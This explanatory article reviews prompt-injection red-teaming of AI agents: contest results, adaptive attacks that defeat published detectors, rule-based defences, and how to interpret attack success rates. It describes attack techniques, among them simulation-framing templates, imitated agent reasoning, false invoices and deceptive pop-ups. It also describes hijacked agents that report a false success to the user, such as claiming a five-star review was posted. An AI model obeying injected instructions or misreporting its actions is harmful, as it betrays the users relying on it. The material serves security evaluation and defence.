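| What the agent did | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Carried out a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Pursued a conflicting objective | 7.0% | not reported |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones overall, and nearly nine times as often for prohibited actions, the category closest to forwarding a tax document. One plausible reason is that developers have long trained models to refuse bad requests from users, but have had less practice with bad requests inside data. But the two kinds of attack also used different scenarios, so part of the gap could be because the indirect scenarios were easier.

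The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the totals. Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%, but the overall rate given with this table is 12.7%. The difference may arise because the paper defines its rate as successes per user session, and a session can include several messages. The comparison between direct and indirect attacks is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

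Gray Swan built a benchmark called ART from 4,700 of the successful attacks. When the researchers replayed these against 19 models, using one attack per scenario, each model failed in between 20% and 60% of the scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly all of the scenarios, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest.

Some models have since come close to the maximum score on this benchmark, but in late 2025 attacks still often succeeded given enough attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks got through to that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% of the time within 100, with rates as high as 92% for rival models. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting ART because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several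 releases. A model's score on a fixed list of old attacks is weak evidence of how it will handle new ones, as Anthropic itself warns, so the organisers needed another contest.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The second contest, whose results Gray Swan published in March 2026, ran for three weeks and covered only indirect attacks. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes, making more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts.

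A participant picked a scenario and an anonymised model, then saw a conversation that stopped at a tool output containing a blank. The participant filled the blank with an injection, and the agent continued from there. Most scenarios involved agents that called tools, such as email assistants and smart-home controllers, or agents that wrote code. In eight scenarios, the agent operated a computer through its screen.

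Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other two Claude models were at 1.0% and 1.3%. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. A model's developer predicted the attack success rate better than its capability did, which suggests that training matters more.

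The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, looks less secure when successful attacks are counted by scenario instead of by attempt. With four pilot scenarios excluded, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that called tools, 3.1% against agents that operated a computer and 2.5% against agents that wrote code. The organisers had built the coding scenarios from records of real coding sessions, while language models had simulated parts of the others. The organisers suspect that the realistic sessions looked more like the models' safety training. If so, the higher rates for the other agents may partly reflect artificial scenarios.

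### Hiding the attack from the user

An attack in the Arena had to pass two checks. A program first checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for instance by comparing its tool call with the one the attacker was supposed to provoke. A language model then scored the agent's last turn on one to three criteria written for the scenario, without access to the injection or the agent's reasoning.

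The criteria usually required the reply to give no sign that anything unusual had happened. Some also required a false explanation. In one scenario, a user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, and the attacker used an injection in an existing review to try to make it post a one-star review instead. The attack succeeded only if the assistant posted the one-star review and told the user that it had posted the five-star one.

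This requirement matters because many users see only the final reply. If it reads like an ordinary summary, they won't know that the assistant has just forwarded a tax document, so they won't warn the bank.

Requiring the reply to pass the second check also makes the published rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second check in about 53% of those, which gives the published 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's published rate is 0.5%, but its reply passed in only 23.7% of the cases where it took the action, so it took the action in about 2% of attempts (0.5% divided by 0.237). For a theft, the rate of harmful action is the relevant one, because the damage is done once the email is sent.

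The contest measured whether an attack goes undetected by a user who relies on the agent's reply, though Dziemian describes it more broadly as measuring whether an attack goes undetected. The harmful tool call still appears in the trajectory, where an online monitor can check it before it runs. The organisers had asked vendors to switch off any filters in front of their models, so the contest did not test whether a detector or monitor would have caught these attacks.

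### Attacks that work on more than one model

After the contest, the organisers ran 2,679 successful attacks against each of the 13 contest models and two others, leaving out computer-use attacks for models that could not read images. The attacks worked in 53% of cases on the most vulnerable model, Qwen3 VL 235B, and in 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. They worked in 16% of cases on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

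Attacks carried over mainly from strong models to weak ones. Those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. In the 2025 contest, too, attacks that broke the more robust models carried over most easily. This makes it hard to develop attacks cheaply on a weak open model and then use them on a strong commercial one. But an attacker who breaks the strongest model has probably found an attack that works on many products.

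The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 rest on only 44 attacks, so the exact percentages could easily shift. Many attacks that had originally succeeded against a model failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model, so success depended partly on luck. The organisers tried each attack only once per model in this test, so an attack that failed might have worked on a second try.

Some attacks needed hardly any changes to work in new settings. One template presented the whole conversation as a simulation with a control panel, so that the injected text appeared to come from whoever was running the simulation. Near-identical versions succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In 2025, a single template had succeeded in 58% of the scenarios tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, with only the harmful request changed.

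Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports a similar finding from a contest the company ran with the University of California, Berkeley. Among the 1,433 winning attacks, essentially the same trick got a fake approval past an expenses agent and inflated an order on a supply agent. A company with several agents should therefore test any attack that works on one of them against the others.

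The Arena results don't clearly show which kind of trick works best. Text that imitated the agent's own reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, but most other types were between 3% and 4%. Participants combined about four types per attempt, so these rates don't isolate the effect of any one type. The organisers had also switched off the models' reasoning by default, and imitation reasoning might work differently on a model that produces its own.

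Attacks that transfer well are also useful for testing new models. Gray Swan and its partners ran a further round in early 2026 with 28 new scenarios and selected 1,130 transferable attacks as a successor to ART. Anthropic reports the chance that at least one attack succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
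| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so the setup did not obviously favour Claude. But the test again used a fixed list of attacks, so the figures measure only how well models resist attacks that people had found by early 2026.

### Successes kept pace with attempts

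Participants in the Arena kept breaking models at a roughly constant rate until the end. Successes should have become rarer if the models had only a few weaknesses and each could be used only once.

Participants could reuse a trick in another scenario or on another model, and each success counted, so the steady rate of successes does not mean that they kept discovering new weaknesses. For some models, successes came faster once someone had found a template that worked widely. One would expect a steady rate from people reusing a few good ideas on targets that stayed the same throughout. The curve might have looked different if developers had fixed each weakness as it came up.

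Either way, a longer contest would have produced more successes. The total of 8,648 and the number of scenarios in which Claude Opus 4.5 was successfully attacked both reflect how long people kept trying as well as how vulnerable the models were.

### How far the rates apply outside the contest

The organisers' rates could understate how often single-turn attacks work, because they leave out harmful actions that the agent's reply gave away, and a better attacker with more time could do better than the average participant. The organisers call the rates an upper bound because participants saw the conversation and the required action beforehand, but that advantage does not rule out higher rates.

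The 50 most active participants, about a tenth of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of both the attempts and the successes, so the average participant doesn't represent the people who did most of the work. One person produced all the successful attacks in the group based on the simulation template. If that person had not entered, the contest might have found no attack that worked so widely, and the same models would have looked safer.

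Participants also chose their own targets, so some models and scenarios received more attempts than others. Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 19,600. Dividing successes by attempts corrects for the number of tries but not for how skilled the attackers were. A model's attack success rate would be too low if the best attackers avoided it because it looked hopeless, or too high if they sought it out for the challenge.

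The comparison between models is more reliable than the rates themselves. Models with higher attack success rates had not attracted more participants, and the models' ranking changed little throughout the contest. The 17-fold gap between the best and worst models is also too large for uneven attention alone to explain. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse the data, and its post *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends using such results to compare the models a company might adopt.

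A company choosing a model for its email assistant could reasonably have used this evidence to prefer Claude Opus 4.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not to conclude that one hostile email in 200 would succeed. That figure averages over strong and weak attacks, whereas a competent attacker would send the email that had already worked in testing. The attacks were also run on invented scenarios, without the company's own tools or filters.

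## Do the defences hold when the attacker adapts to them?

Most detectors and prompt-based defences do much worse against an attacker who keeps revising an attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past all twelve published defences they tested, although attack success rates for most of them had originally been reported as near zero. Defences that limit what an agent may do have held up better, but they have been tested against weaker attacks, and some also block much of the user's own work.

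### Why testers assume an informed attacker

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Security researchers still judge defences by this standard. An operator must choose and deploy a detector before the attack, and the attacker can then study it, often by downloading a free copy.

A fixed list of attacks doesn't test whether a defence holds against an attacker who adapts to it, because nobody wrote those attacks to beat that defence. The developers may also have trained the defence on the same attacks or similar ones, and a recent model may resist published attacks without any defence. Nasr and colleagues found that the standard attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks, never worked on GPT-5 Mini even with no defence, so any detector in front of that model would have got a perfect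 score. An attack that adapted to the model succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, measured how much adapting helps the attacker on 1,024 tasks for browser agents, using injections that came mostly from live websites. They first tried each injection unchanged. If it failed, one language model analysed the agent's response to find out why and another rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in total. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the agent's model. Rewriting raised the success rate to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against five other models.

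Part of the increase may come from repetition, since the rewritten attacks had up to 64 tries and an agent can respond differently to the same text. The attacker's goal also mattered. Against Claude Sonnet 5, 41% of attacks succeeded when the goal was to change the agent's answer, but only 8% did when the agent had to change something such as a file or a message, as it does when forwarding a tax document.

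### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from tool outputs, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that its developers optimised against known attacks. They also tested three defences that train the model on examples of attacks (StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers) and four detectors: PIGuard, Meta's PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and one from Protect AI. The last two, DataSentinel and MELON, run a hidden test on the tool output. RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, and most of the others are meant to stop prompt injection.

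Every attack followed the usual cycle of testing and revising, but the attackers differed in how they came up with new text:

- **Gradient-based attacks** calculate from the model's internals which changes of wording make the desired output more likely. They need white-box access, and the researchers found them unreliable and used them only on RPO.
- **Reinforcement learning** gives an attacker model five tries per session and reinforces whatever scores well.
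- **Automated search** works much as AgentVigil does, with Gemini 2.5 Pro rewriting the texts and another language model rating each result from 1 to 10.
- **Human attackers** competed online for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part.

For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work. The table shows how automated search performed against the eight defences they tested on AgentDojo, using 80 scenarios. An attack counted as successful if any of up to 800 queries worked. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the MetaSecAlign row, where MetaSecAlign is the model.

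| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% (1% on MetaSecAlign) | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% (2% as first reported) | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
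| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The other four defences did no better. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and DataSentinel.

Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success rate of even the fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 1% attack success rate for Spotlighting comes from combining it with MetaSecAlign, which held the same attack to 5% by itself. PIGuard and MELON are better examples of how a fixed test can mislead, because they stopped every fixed attack but failed in most scenarios once the attacker adapted.

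PIGuard made attacks harder. Attacks failed in 29% of scenarios, and successful ones took a median of 46 queries instead of 13. But with PIGuard, the agent completed only about half as many of the user's tasks. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether detectors would remain this resistant at a false-positive rate low enough for practical use.

Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's action as a routine step that the agent had to take before helping the user. Genuine office notices often read the same way, so a detector that checks only the text can't catch these attacks without raising more false alarms.

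The MELON defence checks for tool calls that the agent also makes when it can't see the user's request. On Llama 3.3 70B, the attacker model's search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when it had no information about MELON. When given a full description of the defence, the attacker model wrote text that called for the harmful action only during the user's real task, and the success rate rose to 95%.

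### People against automated search

The search and the human participants both attacked 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and the participants collectively succeeded on all of them. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people attempted each combination while the search ran only once. Three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search. People are still worth including in a test, because together they broke combinations that the search did not.

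The participants did not know which defence they faced, if any, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Most of their attempts failed. On one pair of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. With some other defences, attacks succeeded more often. The share against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 29% to 44% with Spotlighting, for example, though this probably had more to do with who attempted each challenge, and how often, than with Spotlighting.

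### How far these results reach

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that a stranger sending an email would lack. When the search attacked a detector, it received the detector's verdict after each try, along with a confidence score that showed how close the text came to passing. They also did not limit computing power, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence at all. The search rarely needed its full allowance, and its success rate usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries.

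The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest, GPT-5 Mini, was harder to attack than the others. The search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expected a larger search budget to raise these rates.

They still think detectors are worth using, because detectors are easy to install and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Those may include many of the repetitive injections on the open web, but a company shouldn't expect a detector to stop someone who is targeting that company specifically.

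### An attacker who sees only success or failure

*AutoDojo* tested ten defences against an attacker with much less information. A language model sees the best attack texts so far and how often each worked, guesses what kind of defence is in place, and writes a new text. It does this six times. Each text has to work across several user requests, because a real attacker plants one message without knowing what the user will ask.

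Even this attacker got past the detectors more often than the fixed attack did. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 28% against PIGuard and from 7% to 15% against Protect AI's detector. The success rate also depended heavily on the agent's model. Against PIGuard, the same method reached 5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and under 1% on Claude Haiku 4.5, which resisted nearly all the attacks even without a defence.

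The researchers also tried giving the attacker PIGuard's confidence scores and the reason for each failure. The attacker's success rate fell from 28% to 23%, because the new texts got past the detector more often but persuaded the agent less often. The scores may therefore explain little of the gap between these rates and the 71% that Nasr and colleagues found. Their larger query budget and freedom to tailor each attack to a single user request could matter more.

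More attacks got past detectors when the user's request was vague. When the user left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, 54% of attacks got past PIGuard. When the user specified the action and its details, 17% did. The 54% figure comes from only 24 cases, but the pattern was similar for other detectors.

In one successful attack, a user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, which the attacker had filled with false payment details laid out like an ordinary invoice. The file contained nothing that read as a command to an AI system, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker.

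Some defences lose only part of their effect when the attacker adapts to them. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested a defence for medical AI systems on 100 exam questions, against an attacker who could rewrite a text up to five times. The attacker succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases with the defence and in 54% to 84% without it.

### Late-2026 models and stronger attackers

By autumn 2026, the newest models had become hard to attack with published methods. To find out whether these models were secure, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built a stronger attacker, described in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. The attacker consists of sixteen AI agents that work on the same scenario in eight teams, each starting from a different strategy. The agents test their own attack texts, post notes on a shared board and look up the best texts others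 have found. Together they can query the target 320 times.

The researchers tried this on 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model tried.

| Target model | Within 150 queries | Within 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
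| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon is much more resistant than the others, but how secure it looks depends on the attacker. Attacking agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash broke at most 1% of scenarios within 150 queries, so a company that tested Argon with them would have found almost nothing wrong. The stronger attacker was better at making the unwanted tool call look like a necessary part of the user's task, and its agents converged faster on a promising approach.

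These rates may differ from the rate of successful thefts, because the attacker's goal was a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a blood pressure reading during a tutoring task. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising that an action was harmful. A model that accepts a stranger's instruction to log a reading might still refuse to forward a tax document.

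They also switched off the defences that Google places around its Gemini models. In a smaller test on AgentDojo with those defences on, a weaker version of the attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 queries. The two tests had different budgets and goals, so comparing them doesn't show how much protection Google's defences add.

### Adaptive attacks on web agents

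Attackers can use pop-ups to target agents that operate websites from screenshots. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested defences on 360 pages built from ten real websites. Each page had a pop-up that looked routine, such as a request to sign in again or prove that the visitor was human. Its button led to a malicious download, a fake sign-in page or a request for permissions. The harmful destination appeared only in the page's code, so a defence that checked only the screenshot could not detect it.

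The attacker had a description of how each defence worked and up to ten tries at rewording and restyling the pop-up, with feedback after each one. A run counted as compromised if the agent requested the file, typed anything into the fake sign-in page or granted the permission before the defence intervened. Averaged over the defences, the attacker compromised 91.87% of runs for agents that saw only screenshots (ten defences) and 91.99% for agents that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields (eleven defences).

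Adaptation explains only a small part of those averages. With no defence at all, the original pop-ups had already compromised the agents in 92.0% and 89.3% of runs, and most of the defences made almost no difference to that. The effect of adaptation is visible only for the few that had worked:

| Defence and type of agent | Original pop-ups | Adapted pop-ups |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, screenshots and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
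| SnapGuard, screenshots only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense, screenshots only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction, screenshots only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction, screenshots and page elements | 70.4% | 74.1% |

SnapGuard's good results on the original pages were partly accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on how complex the image was, and the plain borders in many screenshots set it off. An attacker could evade this check by changing the background. DeAction, which checks whether each action fits the user's task, held up better on one type of agent, but with that agent it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

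Zhang and colleagues then retrained one detector on their attack pages. It stopped all of the original attacks but also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general.

All of these agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that the pop-ups easily misled, so the averages are weak evidence about the best commercial agents. The successful pages also compromised two other open models, in 84% to 95% of runs on average. An attacker could therefore prepare a page on one model and use it against another without testing it there.

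### Rules that limit the agent's actions

Rewording an attack is less useful when ordinary software decides which tool calls may run. Nasr and colleagues left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted, because their attacks would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results are therefore not evidence against this kind of defence.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, June 2026) tested Progent, a defence in which a language model writes rules for the agent's tool calls and ordinary software enforces them. The model can also update the rules as the agent works, so an attacker can try to persuade it to loosen them. The researchers wrote an attack by hand that presented the harmful action as harmless and already approved, so that the model would add it to the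 permitted actions.

| AgentDojo tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email, calendar and files | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held, but the test was small and the attack may have been weak. The adapted attack did worse on average than the standard one, probably because its reassuring wording also made the agent less likely to act on it. The researchers used one attack template and did not search automatically for better ones. They tested only eight user tasks of each type, although they repeated the whole study three times with similar results. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a model so weak that it ignored every injection in the email, calendar and file tasks even without a defence. The researchers' company builds security tools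 on the same principle.

Progent's protection reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many model calls.

*AutoDojo* tested an attacker who did search for better texts. On GPT-4o-mini, this attacker succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 8.2% for the fixed attack. Neither attack succeeded against CaMeL, which plans from the user's request alone. But CaMeL reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 67% to 26%. Progent reduced that share only slightly, but on AgentDyn, where agents often need instructions from outside content, agents using Progent completed fewer than 7% of the harmless tasks.

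Results also depend on how a company applies the rules. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to agents that work through a command line, and neither adaptation measurably improved security. The paper limits that conclusion to its own versions. Such rules may be hard to apply to a command line, because a single tool can do almost anything.

Narisetty and colleagues point to an attack they did not try, in which the attacker reaches the goal using only actions that the rules allow. The false invoice comes close to this attack, since the user had asked for a payment and a rule that permits payments would permit the false one too. A stricter rule could accept payment details only from the user, but it would also block genuine bills, whose details also come from the file.

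## What does a low attack success rate prove?

A low attack success rate proves only that the attackers tested rarely succeeded against that setup in the number of tries they had. A better attacker can achieve a much higher rate. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that an attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios. A stronger version of the same attacker succeeded in 90.93% in the same scenarios.

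### One model, many rates

The table combines results from two Anthropic system cards, the documents in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. One is the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, and the other is the card for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, made 200 attempts at each coding and computer-use scenario. The browser test allowed ten attempts per scenario. In every row the model could reason before acting.

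| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Safeguards against injection | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, July | None | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Browser, July | Detector and monitor | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Computer use, July | None | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Coding, July | None | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding, September | None | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Coding, September, stronger attacker | None | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
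| Coding, September, stronger attacker | Detector | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The July per-attempt attack success rates for coding and computer use are almost identical, but Shade broke about a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. A company would learn little about either surface from the per-attempt rate alone.

Safeguards make a similarly large difference. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, the May card for Claude Opus 4.8, the previous model in the series, reports that 31.5% of browser attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. In July Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with auto mode, which combines an injection detector with a monitor of tool calls, and one of 1,290 attempts succeeded (0.08%).

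An attack success rate measured "with safeguards" is hard to interpret unless the developer specifies which ones. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic found that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone. Adding its browser extension's original safeguards reduced the rate only slightly, to 7.6%, while improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4%.

The same safeguard can also help one model far more than another. Against the stronger coding attacker, the detector cut the success rate by four-fifths on Opus 5 but by only about a fifth on Claude Sonnet 5, from 19.47% to 15.76%. This may be because attacks subtle enough to fool Sonnet 5 also tend to get past the detector. A company therefore can't assume that a reduction measured on one model will hold for another.

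Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks than the older one. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, with attack success rates of 2.68% and 9.26%, but much less safe against the stronger one, with rates of 90.93% and 56.87%.

Anthropic describes the new test as highly permissive, because the attacker trains on the same 40 scenarios it is scored on. Real attackers rarely know the target so well, and repeated failures may expose them. These are good reasons not to treat 91% as the chance that a real attack succeeds. But the older attacker also trained on those scenarios, so its success rates were low mainly because it was weaker, not because the test was stricter.

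### Why fifteen attempts are not fifteen times as dangerous

If every attempt had the same chance p of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.5% and k = 15, this gives 1 − 0.995¹⁵, or 7.2%. On Gray Swan's benchmark of recorded attacks, Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 0.5% for one attempt but only 5.5% within 15 attempts. Rounding does not explain the difference, since even an unrounded rate of 0.45%, the lowest that rounds to 0.5%, would give 6.5%.

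The gap is usually wider when the single-attempt rate is higher or the attacker gets more tries. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder, and those for Claude Opus 4.6, which operated a desktop computer, from VentureBeat's report on that model's February 2026 card.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Success if attempts were independent | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
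| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

For Opus 4.6, independent attempts would have reached 78.6% by about the eighth try. Instead, some scenarios held out for all 200.

The main reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. In an invented test of 100 scenarios, each attempt succeeds 10% of the time in five scenarios and never in the other 95. The average success rate is 0.5% per attempt, the same as for Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, the attacker has a 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%, chance of breaking each weak scenario, so the average over all 100 is only about 4%. With 200 attempts, the average approaches its maximum of 5%. If every scenario had the same 0.5% rate, 200 attempts would break 63% of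 them.

Learning from failures instead raises the success rate over repeated attempts, because it makes later attempts better than earlier ones. Attackers may have learned even where reported rates fall below the figure for independent attempts, but differences between scenarios, and perhaps between attacks, outweighed any learning.

Compounding a single-attempt success rate over repeated attempts will usually overstate how many scenarios a persistent attacker can break, but reporting the single-attempt rate alone hides the scenarios that the attacker will almost certainly break.

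### Averages conceal the weak scenarios

The Opus 5 results show how uneven the risk can be. In July's browser test without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded overall, but all the successes were in 11 of the 129 scenarios. In those 11, about 43% of attempts succeeded. A company whose agent does something similar to one of them faces a risk more than ten times the published average, and most other companies face less than the average.

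The results of the computer-use test were even more uneven. Shade succeeded in about 15 of 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario, where its success rate was 7.5%.

Opus 4.6's figures probably have a similar structure. The success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, which matches 11 out of 14, and the 57.1% rate with safeguards matches 8 out of 14. Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios. If the February test did too, the safeguards stopped every attack in three more scenarios, but a persistent attacker could still break the other eight.

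Attack success rates also vary by how the agent is used. On the September version of Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic reports an overall rate of 1.0% for Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts, with 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for agents that call tools. An average over the three depends on how many scenarios of each kind the benchmark contains, and a company's workload is unlikely to have the same mix.

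Successful attacks also vary in severity, which matters more to users than a small change in the average success rate. A 1% rate would be tolerable if each success only added an odd sentence to a summary, but alarming if each one forwarded a tax document. Anthropic checked the successful attacks in its September browser test by hand and judged them all to be in low-severity scenarios.

### What zero successes can establish

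No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 browser scenarios when auto mode was on. Zero successes do not imply a true rate of zero, because a small sample can easily miss a rare event. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

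With no failures in 129 trials, the upper limit on the true failure rate is 2.3%. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Fable 5.1 with auto mode on also had no failures in the September card's 110 browser scenarios, which gives a limit of 2.7%.

The number of scenarios is a safer count than the number of attempts, because attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, as the results without safeguards showed. Ten failed attempts at one scenario are therefore much weaker evidence than one failed attempt at each of ten scenarios. Treating ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios as 1,290 independent trials would lower the upper limit on the success rate to about 0.23%, but it would overstate the evidence.

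VentureBeat reports that in May, with reasoning off and safeguards on, no attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. In July, Anthropic reported one success in 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 with reasoning off and auto mode on. The safeguards may have differed between the two tests, but the results would not conflict even if the safeguards were the same, because at such a low success rate another run could easily record no successes.

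The formula also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, which Anthropic's browser scenarios are not. The company chose scenarios in which the agent would always encounter the attack, and professional red-teamers wrote the attacks, so the test is harder than an ordinary day's browsing. But Anthropic says that the attacks in the September test were first developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied to newer models. Someone who practised against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on might find attacks that these red-teamers did not. Because these differences have opposite effects, the success rate of real attacks could be above or below 2.7%. That figure accounts only for the chance error in a random sample.

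### Six thousand failed emails

A public challenge in 2026 also recorded no successful attacks, over a much larger number of attempts. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) discusses this experiment by Fernando Irarrázaval, who invited people to email his AI assistant and try to make it leak a secret. The assistant used OpenClaw, software for running personal agents, with Opus 4.6 as the model. Its instructions prohibited it from revealing credentials, changing its own files, running commands or sending data out because of something in an email.

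About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none got the secret. The challenge cost Irarrázaval $500 in model use, and Google suspended the assistant's account because it received so many emails.

If the attempts were independent random trials, zero successes in 6,000 would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.05%. When the same model operated a desktop computer, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. The two tests differed in attack surface, instructions, attackers and goal, so the results are compatible. A company can therefore learn little about its own risk just from knowing which model it uses.

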